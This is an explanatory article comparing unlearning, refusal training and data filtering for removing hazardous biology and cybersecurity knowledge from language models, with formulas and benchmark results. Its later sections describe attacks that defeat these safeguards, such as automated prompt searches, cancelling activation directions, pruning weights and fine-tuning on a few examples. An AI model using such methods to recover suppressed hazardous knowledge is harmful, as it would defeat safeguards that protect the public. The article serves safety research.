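# Unlearning compared with refusal training and pretraining data filtering in language models

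## Three ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and in the process picks up facts on almost every subject people write about. A small share of those facts could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge from users has three main options. Refusal fine-tuning trains the finished model to decline certain requests. Unlearning changes the finished model's weights so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Data filtering removes the relevant documents from the collection before training begins. The methods differ most in how easily someone can get the knowledge back.

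### Where each method acts

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the collected text through the network and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next token. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a second stage that gave extra weight to instructive and specialist text. Developers then use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. They filter data before pretraining, but apply refusal fine-tuning and unlearning to a model that has already been trained on the unfiltered text.

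That order matters because nobody can delete a fact from the weights like a row in a database. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge spreads across many parameters that also serve other facts.

Suppose a developer wanted a model to hide a harmless fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. With refusal fine-tuning, the developer adds training examples in which a user asks for the capital and the model politely declines. The model learns to decline too, but the link between Canberra and Australia remains in its weights, and a user who phrases the question oddly enough may still get the answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as developers' primary safeguard and cites a series of attacks that get around it.

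For unlearning, the developer starts from the same trained model, gathers texts about Canberra and trains the model a little further so that it handles those texts badly. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the texts worse, while representation misdirection (RMU) pushes its internal activations on them towards a fixed random direction. When asked for Australia's capital, the unlearned model might say Sydney or produce nonsense, but it may still contain the knowledge.

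With filtering, the developer searches the collection before pretraining and drops the pages that give the fact away. The model never learns the fact, so it doesn't need training to refuse or forget it, and would probably guess Sydney because Sydney is the larger city. But finding all the pages is hard. A good model can work out the capital from a report of a debate in the federal parliament in Canberra, even if the report never uses the word "capital", while a filter strict enough to drop every page that mentions Canberra also removes a lot of text about Australian politics. Real collections have the same problem. Unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, according to earlier work that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discusses, so dropping whole documents can remove too much good text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much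 rather than too little.

Refusal and unlearning can be harder to tell apart than in this example. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) count training a model to answer "I don't know" as a kind of unlearning. It is useful to distinguish the two by aim, since refusal fine-tuning doesn't try to erase what the model knows.

### What to forget and what to keep

Unlearning needs two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. One part of the training objective worsens the model's performance on the forget set, while another preserves its performance on the retain set. Without the second part, performance also falls on text outside the forget set, because the model uses the same parameters for the knowledge it should lose and the knowledge it should keep.

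Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers in PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature, and their cybersecurity set from filtered GitHub pages. They did not train on the test questions. They aimed to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it, which is harder than making a model fail particular questions. They first built the retain set from papers in neighbouring subjects, such as general biology, but found that RMU worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, since similar text taught the model some of the lost material again. They used Wikipedia articles instead, which made the unlearning less precise because general articles do little to show where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

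Just as unlearning uses a forget set, filtering uses examples to define what the filter should catch. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of blocked terms from the 24,453 documents in Li and colleagues' biology forget set, so the best-known unlearning method and the largest open filtering experiment share a definition of the target.

### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is suppressed if it stays in the weights but does not appear in the model's outputs, and removed if it is no longer in the weights. Refusal fine-tuning is designed to suppress knowledge. Pretraining data filtering prevents the model from learning it, if the filter catches enough. Researchers dispute whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it, and most of the experiments on unlearning bear on this question.

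Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it, placing gradient ascent in the first group and RMU in the second. Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, present it as removing hazardous knowledge, but concede that it may obfuscate more than it unlearns because it changes only three layers of the network. A method that aims at removal may not achieve it. Shankar and colleagues describe an intermediate level between removal and suppression, at which the knowledge is weakened inside the model but still partly recoverable. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed reaches true forgetting, by which they mean equivalence to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives this equivalence as the traditional goal of unlearning.

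Ren and colleagues suggest that a data-protection law may require real removal, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough to control what the model outputs. Shankar and colleagues, however, list true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge. Much of this disagreement is about who has the model and what they can do to it.

### The WMDP benchmark

Comparing these methods requires a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. Most of the experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four possible answers. (The launch post, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave 4,157, a figure that still appears in older accounts.) Academics and technical consultants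 wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The WMDP benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands: general science, which a model should keep; truly hazardous information, which no public test should contain; and, between them, the precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. WMDP tests the middle band, on the assumption that a model without that knowledge also lacks the truly hazardous information. To check this, they used 122 biosecurity questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive facts. It is weaker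 evidence about weapons capability, because both sets test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a project.

Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions and the larger Yi-34B scored 75.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Li and colleagues point out that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

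A score near 25% is harder to interpret. It shows that the model did not pick out the right answers in this format, but a model with suppressed knowledge and a model that never had any can both score this low. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the model still works. SCRUB, an older unlearning method that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B for comparison, cut the biology score to 43.8% but also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them.

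After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions, which Li and colleagues describe as near random. That is too high for guessing alone, since on a test of roughly 1,200 questions a pure guesser scores within about two and a half points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty. The excess need not reflect knowledge of biology, however, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

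How testers collect answers also matters when refusal training is one of the methods compared. Li and colleagues scored models by which of the letters A, B, C and D they rated most likely, so refusals could not affect the score, and a model that would refuse in conversation could still score highly. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in a UK government library of tests, has the model write out its choice and computes plain accuracy. A refusal there would presumably count as a wrong answer, so a model could appear to lack knowledge that it was only refusing to give.

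### What the user can do to the model

With the most limited kind of access, users can only send prompts to a model on the company's servers, and the company can monitor what goes in and out. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model by supplying examples for the company to train on, while the weights stay on its servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, train them further and alter the activations while the model runs, all unobserved, and nobody can recall the copies. Shankar and colleagues use the security terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for similar levels of access, though their middle level depends more on what an attacker knows about the model's construction than on a fine-tuning service.

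Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that stay on a company's servers. They left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model because, if a customer's fine-tuning brought hazardous knowledge back, the company could apply unlearning again before letting anyone use the result. That reasoning holds as long as the company repeats the procedure for every customized model. It would not protect a model whose weights are public, and they say that relearning in open models remains unsolved.

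A method that does well against prompts can therefore do badly against training. If the knowledge is only suppressed, an attacker who can train the model can undo the suppression without teaching it the facts again. In the Canberra example, a few rounds of training on other geography questions might be enough. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find texts that contain the missing facts and train on enough of them for the model to learn those facts.

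O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that makes the model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to their original values while keeping its activations on benign text the same. The two methods held up roughly equally well against attacks that used only prompts. When fine-tuned on biology papers, the circuit-broken models soon recovered the dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models still scored below an unfiltered one after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, calls this resistance rather than robustness in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on high-quality data.

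O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no training, in which they put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt and asked questions about it. Circuit breaking was a stronger defence than filtering here, because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic even when the prompt supplies the information. A filtered model can still use information it is given. If a user tells it that Canberra is the capital, for example, it will repeat the fact for the rest of the conversation. How much this matters depends on the case, since, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. A company might also make use of the weakness by giving vetted researchers a model connected to a library that other users cannot reach. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

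### Four measures

Claiming that one method is better than another requires specifying the criteria. Shankar and colleagues list effectiveness, preserved usefulness, robustness to recovery and efficiency, which correspond to four quantities that recur in the experiments.

The forget-topic score, usually a WMDP score, measures how much of the unwanted knowledge a model still shows. A general-ability score measures how much the method harms the model's other abilities. The standard test is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, but an average over all of them can hide damage in subjects close to the target. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported one score for high-school and college biology and another for the 53 subjects that remained after they also excluded virology and medical genomics.

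Recovery under further training measures how much of the forget-topic score returns when a tester fine-tunes the model, and after how many steps or tokens. This measure shows the sharpest differences between the methods, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. A weak attack makes any defence look strong, so a recovery figure means little without a description of the attack. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the choice of target, retained data and recovery test all affect the outcomes researchers report.

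The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter used only an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. But a developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining, and one who later discovers a missed topic must either pretrain again or use a method that works on the finished model.

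## How gradient ascent and representation misdirection work

RMU, the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, came out alongside the WMDP benchmark in 2024. It works on a model's internal activations. Most earlier methods for language models worked on the output instead, by training the model to predict the forget set badly. They tended to ruin the rest of the model because of the arithmetic of gradient ascent.

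### Gradient ascent

When a model trains on a text, its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Ordinary training, or gradient descent, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent makes the same calculation on the forget set and moves the weights the opposite way. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is

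L_GA = average of log p over the forget set

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the texts in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that if gradient descent on these texts helped produce the model, ascent on them should roughly undo their influence and leave something close to a model that never saw them.

Early results looked good. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied gradient ascent to text strings that a model had memorized, and reported little or no loss of general ability in larger models. Unlearning the strings in turn worked better than unlearning them all at once, and the results depended heavily on the kind of text. But a few memorized strings take only a few updates to unlearn, while a whole subject takes many more, and gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

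Gradient ascent keeps damaging a model long after it has forgotten the target text, because the loss it maximizes is the negative logarithm of each token's probability. This loss has no maximum, so training can always raise it by making a forgotten token even less likely. Cutting a token's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred adds 2.3 to the loss, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. The updates also don't weaken as the token becomes less likely. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the forgotten token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The strength is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.05, and it approaches 1 as p falls further. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting,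 and this harms the model's other abilities because they depend on the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They measured it with a benchmark from *TOFU* (2024), which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They taught these facts to Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. They scored forgetting by how closely the model behaved like one retrained without those authors. Under gradient ascent, general ability soon fell to zero, while the forgetting score rose briefly and then fell. The fall in the forgetting score makes sense because a model that had never heard of an author would give a fluent wrong answer, whereas the collapsed model wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget only two authors (1%), gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and then declined sharply.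 A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would show when to stop.

### Adding a retain term

The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference minimises

L_GD = (average of −log p over the retain set) − (average of −log p over the forget set)

The first term rewards good predictions on text the model should still handle, and the second is gradient ascent again. Shankar and colleagues describe a general form in which a number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the terms, with plain gradient ascent at one end and ordinary training on the retain set at the other. A common variant, KL minimisation, replaces the first term with a penalty on the difference between the new model's predictions on the retain set and the original model's. (KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions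 are.)

A retain term slows the damage but doesn't remove its cause, because the forget term still has no lower bound. With equal weights, making the forgotten tokens about seven times less likely offsets a rise of 2 in the retain loss, which is a severe loss of fluency, and training can repeat this indefinitely. *LUME* (2025) adds that the result depends on the size of the retain set and may generalize poorly to new examples. *TOFU* tested gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation and concluded that all three were weak methods, useful mainly as baselines. Shankar and colleagues report that they still serve as baselines, and that a version of gradient difference that resets the balance between the two terms during training kept 40% more general ability on the TOFU task than the standard version, for similar forgetting.

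### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget term itself. It adapts a common post-training method, direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers and treats everything in the forget set as one. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

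L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r falls towards zero, the loss falls towards zero too and can go no lower. The update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Both r and the weight start at 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows this for a one-token answer that starts with a probability of 0.5, with β set to 1.

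| Probability now | r | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the model has almost stopped giving the answer, but gradient ascent still pushes the answer's probability down about 500 times as strongly as NPO does.

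The choice of β matters more for longer answers, because r compares the probabilities of whole answers. If training halves the probability of each token in a twenty-token answer, r drops to about one in a million. The weight is then almost zero at β = 1, but still 0.4 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Once training is well under way, ten times as many updates under NPO add only a fixed distance.

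The experiments on invented authors were consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one at the 5% level. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. To their surprise, the retain term also improved forgetting. They suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, roughly as a retrained model would behave. Weighting the retain term too heavily made forgetting worse again.

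These are facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning, and they are separate from everything else it knows. Virology learned throughout pretraining is likely to be harder to separate out. The fading weight may also make unlearning weaker. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent had a stronger effect on the targeted data than NPO did on the same benchmark. NPO is designed to stop early, and an answer that starts at a probability of 0.9 still has a probability of 0.09 when the weight has fallen to 0.18.

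### RMU step by step

RMU computes its loss from the model's activations, not its predictions. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces, one list per token, and passes to the next layer. Li and colleagues reasoned that if an early layer passed on meaningless activations whenever the text was about a hazardous subject, the later layers could make little use of them.

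The developer first picks a layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. Next comes a random direction u, a list of numbers as long as the layer's activations and scaled to a total length of 1. The developer draws u once and uses it throughout. Multiplying it by a constant c gives a target, c·u, which has nothing to do with any subject. Training then pulls the activations on every forget-set token towards that target and keeps the activations on retain-set tokens where they were. The loss has two terms:

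L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

In this formula, t is a token, h(t) is the list of its activations at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the corresponding list from the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The constant c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

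Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and let u be (0.6, 0.8). In the settings that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, α is 1,200 and c is 6.5, which puts the target at (3.9, 5.2). A forget-set token that starts at (1, 0) adds about 35 to the loss, and this amount falls toward zero as the token nears the target. If a retain-set token drifts by just 0.1, its squared distance is 0.01, but multiplying by α adds 12 to the loss. Training can therefore move activations on hazardous text a long way only through weight changes that barely affect activations on ordinary text.

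Unlike the gradient ascent objective, RMU's forget term has a minimum, which it reaches when the activations equal c·u. The gradient shrinks as the activations approach that point, so RMU avoids runaway updates. NPO also avoids them, but by a different method.

Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. They chose the seventh layer for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and the fifteenth for Yi-34B. In these three layers they changed only the multilayer perceptrons, which they took to store knowledge. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, they switched between the two subjects with each update.

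The first version of the method, CUT, steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject instead of in a random direction. When Li and colleagues analysed it, they found that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from making the activations larger. A random direction at the same size worked equally well. In Yi-34B, activations on the forget set grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on ordinary biology papers stayed close to their original size, even though those papers weren't in the retain set.

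In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that random activations in a middle layer lower the model's confidence in every possible next token, so it produces wrong answers or nonsense. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Their refinement, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the size of the original model's activations on the same text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the new target as β‖h₀(t)‖·u, where β is a scaling factor unrelated to the β in NPO.

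A fixed c causes trouble if activations differ in size between layers. A target of length 10 would greatly enlarge activations of length 2 but shrink activations of length 40. The original settings hinted at this problem, since Li and colleagues needed a c of 6.5 for one model and 300 for the other two. Dang and colleagues report that the adaptive version works at most layers and needs no extra computation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU and similar methods disturb activations indiscriminately, and proposes a more selective disturbance. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines.

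### What RMU did to the scores

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open chat models. The table gives each model's scores before and after unlearning, as percentages except for MT-Bench.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
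| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

All three models lost most of the knowledge they had shown on the hazardous topics, while their general knowledge scores fell by one or two points. This was a much better tradeoff than any earlier method had achieved on this benchmark.

But the MMLU average hides losses in subjects close to the target. Yi-34B's score on college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%, while its score on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and on computer security from 84% to 46%. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so the unlearned model would be useless to a student of the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much here. In a side experiment, they used RMU to unlearn law from Zephyr-7B. Its score on legal questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on questions it was supposed to still answer also fell,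 from 71.3% to 37.0%.

They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also had doubts about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. They thought biology was the best candidate, since some of it, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use for defence.

### What they compared it with

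Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other unlearning methods, all on Zephyr-7B. LLMU builds on gradient ascent. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it as adding training on random, mismatched responses and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set but match them on the retain set. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

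None of the three baselines came close. LLMU removed little of the biology knowledge, leaving that score at 59.5%, but severely damaged the model's conversational ability, reducing its MT-Bench score to 1.00. SSD lowered the biology score to 50.2% but also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 40.7%. SCRUB reached the lowest biology score of the three, 43.8%, but the model's conversational ability collapsed, as described above. After these results, Li and colleagues did not run the baselines on the larger models.

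The comparison was not entirely even. Li and colleagues searched over settings for each baseline, but SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, where the usual task is to forget specific training examples. They note that SCRUB does poorly when most of the relevant training data is unavailable, as it was here. NPO was not included because it appeared a month later.

The baselines included neither refusal fine-tuning nor a model pretrained on filtered data. The experiment can therefore show that RMU beats older unlearning methods, but not that unlearning beats either of these simpler approaches. One of the robustness tests came closest to comparing unlearning with refusal, though almost by accident.

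### Tests of robustness

Li and colleagues tried three ways of recovering the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. In the first, they had full access to the model's activations and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from them. They trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. The result supports that conclusion only for knowledge that a linear classifier can read. Later studies have used more thorough methods to test what knowledge remains inside unlearned models.

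The second test used an automated search for text that, added to a question, makes a model answer it. The search changes only the prompt but needs access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues worded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that the ordinary Yi-34B chat model refused both. The search overcame those refusals in under 50 steps. Against the RMU version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. Unlearning did far better than refusal training here, but the test covered only two questions, and Li and colleagues call it a qualitative experiment. Yi-34B also had only the refusals its developer had built in, which were not a serious attempt to protect these topics. Later experiments compared unlearning and refusal training more systematically under the same attacks.

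RMU failed the third test. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. They ran this test with the first releases of the benchmark and the method, but they also conclude that RMU cannot prevent recovery through fine-tuning.

### The setting they had in mind

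That failure weakens the case for RMU less than it might seem, because Li and colleagues designed the method for a company that keeps its weights private and can apply it again after each customer's fine-tuning. The attacks they had in mind were clever prompts and harmful training data submitted through the fine-tuning service.

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning over both refusal training and data filtering. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, can bring out what a refusal-trained model knows, but they say in the launch post that unlearning removes the knowledge altogether. Filtering leaves the knowledge out, but a customer can put it back by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues add that most people who use a model have no say in its pretraining data.

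The objection to filtering needs some care, because fine-tuning also brought the knowledge back in their own unlearned model. Unlearning's advantage here is that a company can repeat it after each customer fine-tunes the model, using only a few hundred updates to three layers, whereas it can filter only once, before pretraining. The company could also do both. It could repeat refusal training after each customer too, so the argument against refusal training has to rest on jailbreaks.

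Li and colleagues also didn't test the sequence they recommend. They applied RMU to publicly released models without first fine-tuning them on hazardous material, as a customer might. Testing that sequence would show whether RMU can remove knowledge a customer has just added, perhaps from texts quite unlike RMU's forget set, while leaving the customer's legitimate training intact.

"The WMDP Benchmark" proposes that a company keep the original model and offer it, after identity checks, to approved users whom unlearning would hurt, such as virologists and security professionals. For open-weight models, the paper claims only that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing the unmodified model.

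## Unlearning and refusal training under the same attacks

Li and colleagues compared unlearning with refusal training using only two questions and Yi-34B's existing refusals. Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared the two methods systematically in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They trained one copy of a model to refuse questions on the WMDP subjects, took two other copies unlearned with RMU and NPO, and tried to recover the knowledge from all three. RMU mostly held up worse than refusal training, and NPO somewhat better.

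### Direct preference optimization and NPO

The refusal training used direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. Each training example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For a hazardous question, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the correct answer. For a harmless question, the correct answer is preferred and the refusal is rejected, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

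Let r be the ratio from the NPO formula, the rejected answer's current probability divided by its original one, and let s be the same ratio for the preferred answer. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log s − β log r)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This simplifies to

L_DPO = (1/β) × average of log(1 + (r/s)^β)

The DPO loss falls if the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by dropping the preferred answer, here the refusal, from the DPO loss. If s stays at 1, the DPO loss becomes (1/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), which is the NPO loss apart from a factor of 2. Training a model to refuse with DPO therefore already penalizes the harmful answer as NPO does.

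The preferred answer affects when that push fades. Suppose β is 1 and a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for the harmful answer and 0.001 for a refusal. Training then raises the refusal to 0.4 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.3, so s is 400 and r is 0.6. The DPO update is down to about 0.3% of its initial strength, although the model would still give the harmful answer three times in ten. The NPO weight depends only on r and would still be 0.75. DPO can nearly stop once refusals are much more common than before, even if the harmful answer is still fairly likely. A smaller β weakens this effect.

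In Zhang and colleagues' tests on invented authors, DPO was among the methods that did not meaningfully forget 5% or 10% of the authors, with or without a retain term. It also made the model answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. The test favours NPO because it compares each model with a retrained one, which would guess at an unfamiliar author instead of declining to answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that "I don't know" answers may be tolerable for a developer who only wants to block unwanted content.

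### The models and the criterion of failure

Łucki and colleagues used Zephyr-7B throughout. For RMU, they used the unlearned version Li and colleagues had released. They trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves, on multiple-choice questions that a small GPT-4 model wrote from the WMDP forget and retain texts, about 10,000 for each collection. The refusals came from a list of 80 stock sentences. In pilot runs, plain NPO soon wrecked the model, so they added a retain term.

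Like Li and colleagues, they scored each model by the answer letter it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score by itself. The DPO model still scored low because its training used the same multiple-choice format and treated the correct letter and option as the rejected answer. Its biology score fell to 27.9%, slightly below both unlearned models.

Łucki and colleagues had full access to the weights and activations, and to the original model. By their criterion, unlearning fails if even one attack recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that reveals almost nothing about the target knowledge (data with little or no mutual information with it). Such attacks can't supply the missing facts, so if the model starts answering correctly, the facts must still have been in its weights. Because one successful attack is enough,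 an unlearning method's worst result matters more than its average. Łucki and colleagues did not say how much accuracy counts as significant.

### Results

The table gives the WMDP biology scores as percentages. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | Access used | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Prompts | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | Activations, unchanged | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
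| Text found by automated search, placed before the question | Weights for the search, then prompts | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Cancelling particular directions in the activations | Activations, altered | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | Weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | Weights | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | Weights | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

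(For DPO in the intermediate-layer test, Łucki and colleagues give 56% in their text and 48.2% in their table.)

The most informative result is in the bottom row, where ten examples from the retain set restored about 92% of the accuracy RMU had lost, compared with 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. MMLU scores moved by less than two points. A thousand such examples restored the full score in all three models. Calling these examples "unrelated" is a slight overstatement, since the retain set consists of general biology, and Li and colleagues had found that neighbouring texts can teach some of the hazardous material. But ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions. By the paper's criterion, both unlearning methods failed, and refusal training failed in the same way.

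RMU did better than DPO in only one test, which read answers from the intermediate layers. Its accuracy there stayed close to chance, as it had when Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text, so someone who only reads them learns little. But Łucki and colleagues easily undid the scrambling by cancelling the directions that separated the unlearned model's activations from the original's, and the RMU model then scored as well as it had before unlearning. This attack needs the original model, which was public. A version that doesn't need it brought the score to between 52.5% and 54.6%, still far above 29.9%.

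Li and colleagues' search for text that unlocks an answer failed against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues succeeded after adapting the search to unlearning. They tuned it on only six questions and found text that raised RMU's score on the whole biology test to 53.9%. They warn that the noise RMU adds to the activations also disrupts a standard search, which can make a model look safer than it is. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge.

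But 53.9% overstates what a user would get from that model in conversation. With the search text, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The text that raised the multiple-choice score most did not always restore normal conversation.

NPO did better than DPO under all six attacks on biology. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in this and suggest that gradient ascent might be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge. NPO also kept slightly more general ability than DPO (52.1% against 49.7% on MMLU), though RMU kept more than either (57.1%).

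The size of NPO's lead over DPO depends on the test. It was about ten points when the testers read intermediate layers, deleted weights or fine-tuned on forget-set examples. It was only three points in the prompt search, and NPO trailed by 1.6 points when the questions were in the model's chat format. The lead mostly disappeared on cybersecurity, where the original model scored 42.6% and fine-tuning on five forget-set examples brought both NPO and DPO back to 40.0%. The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because neither method had lowered the score by more than about ten points.

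### How far the conclusion reaches

Łucki and colleagues conclude that their results call into question the practical benefits of unlearning over safety training. The evidence is strong for RMU when the attacker has the weights. Five of the six attacks on biology recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from a refusal-trained model. Li and colleagues had not designed RMU for open-weight models, so the result matters most to anyone who hoped to use it on such a model.

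The case against unlearning in general is weaker, because NPO did better than refusal training on the main benchmark. This may be because, according to their formulas, NPO keeps lowering the probability of the harmful answer when DPO has nearly stopped. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the NPO model also trained with a learning rate ten times higher than the DPO model's, for three passes through the data instead of two, and with a separate retain term. Any of these differences could have made its changes deeper.

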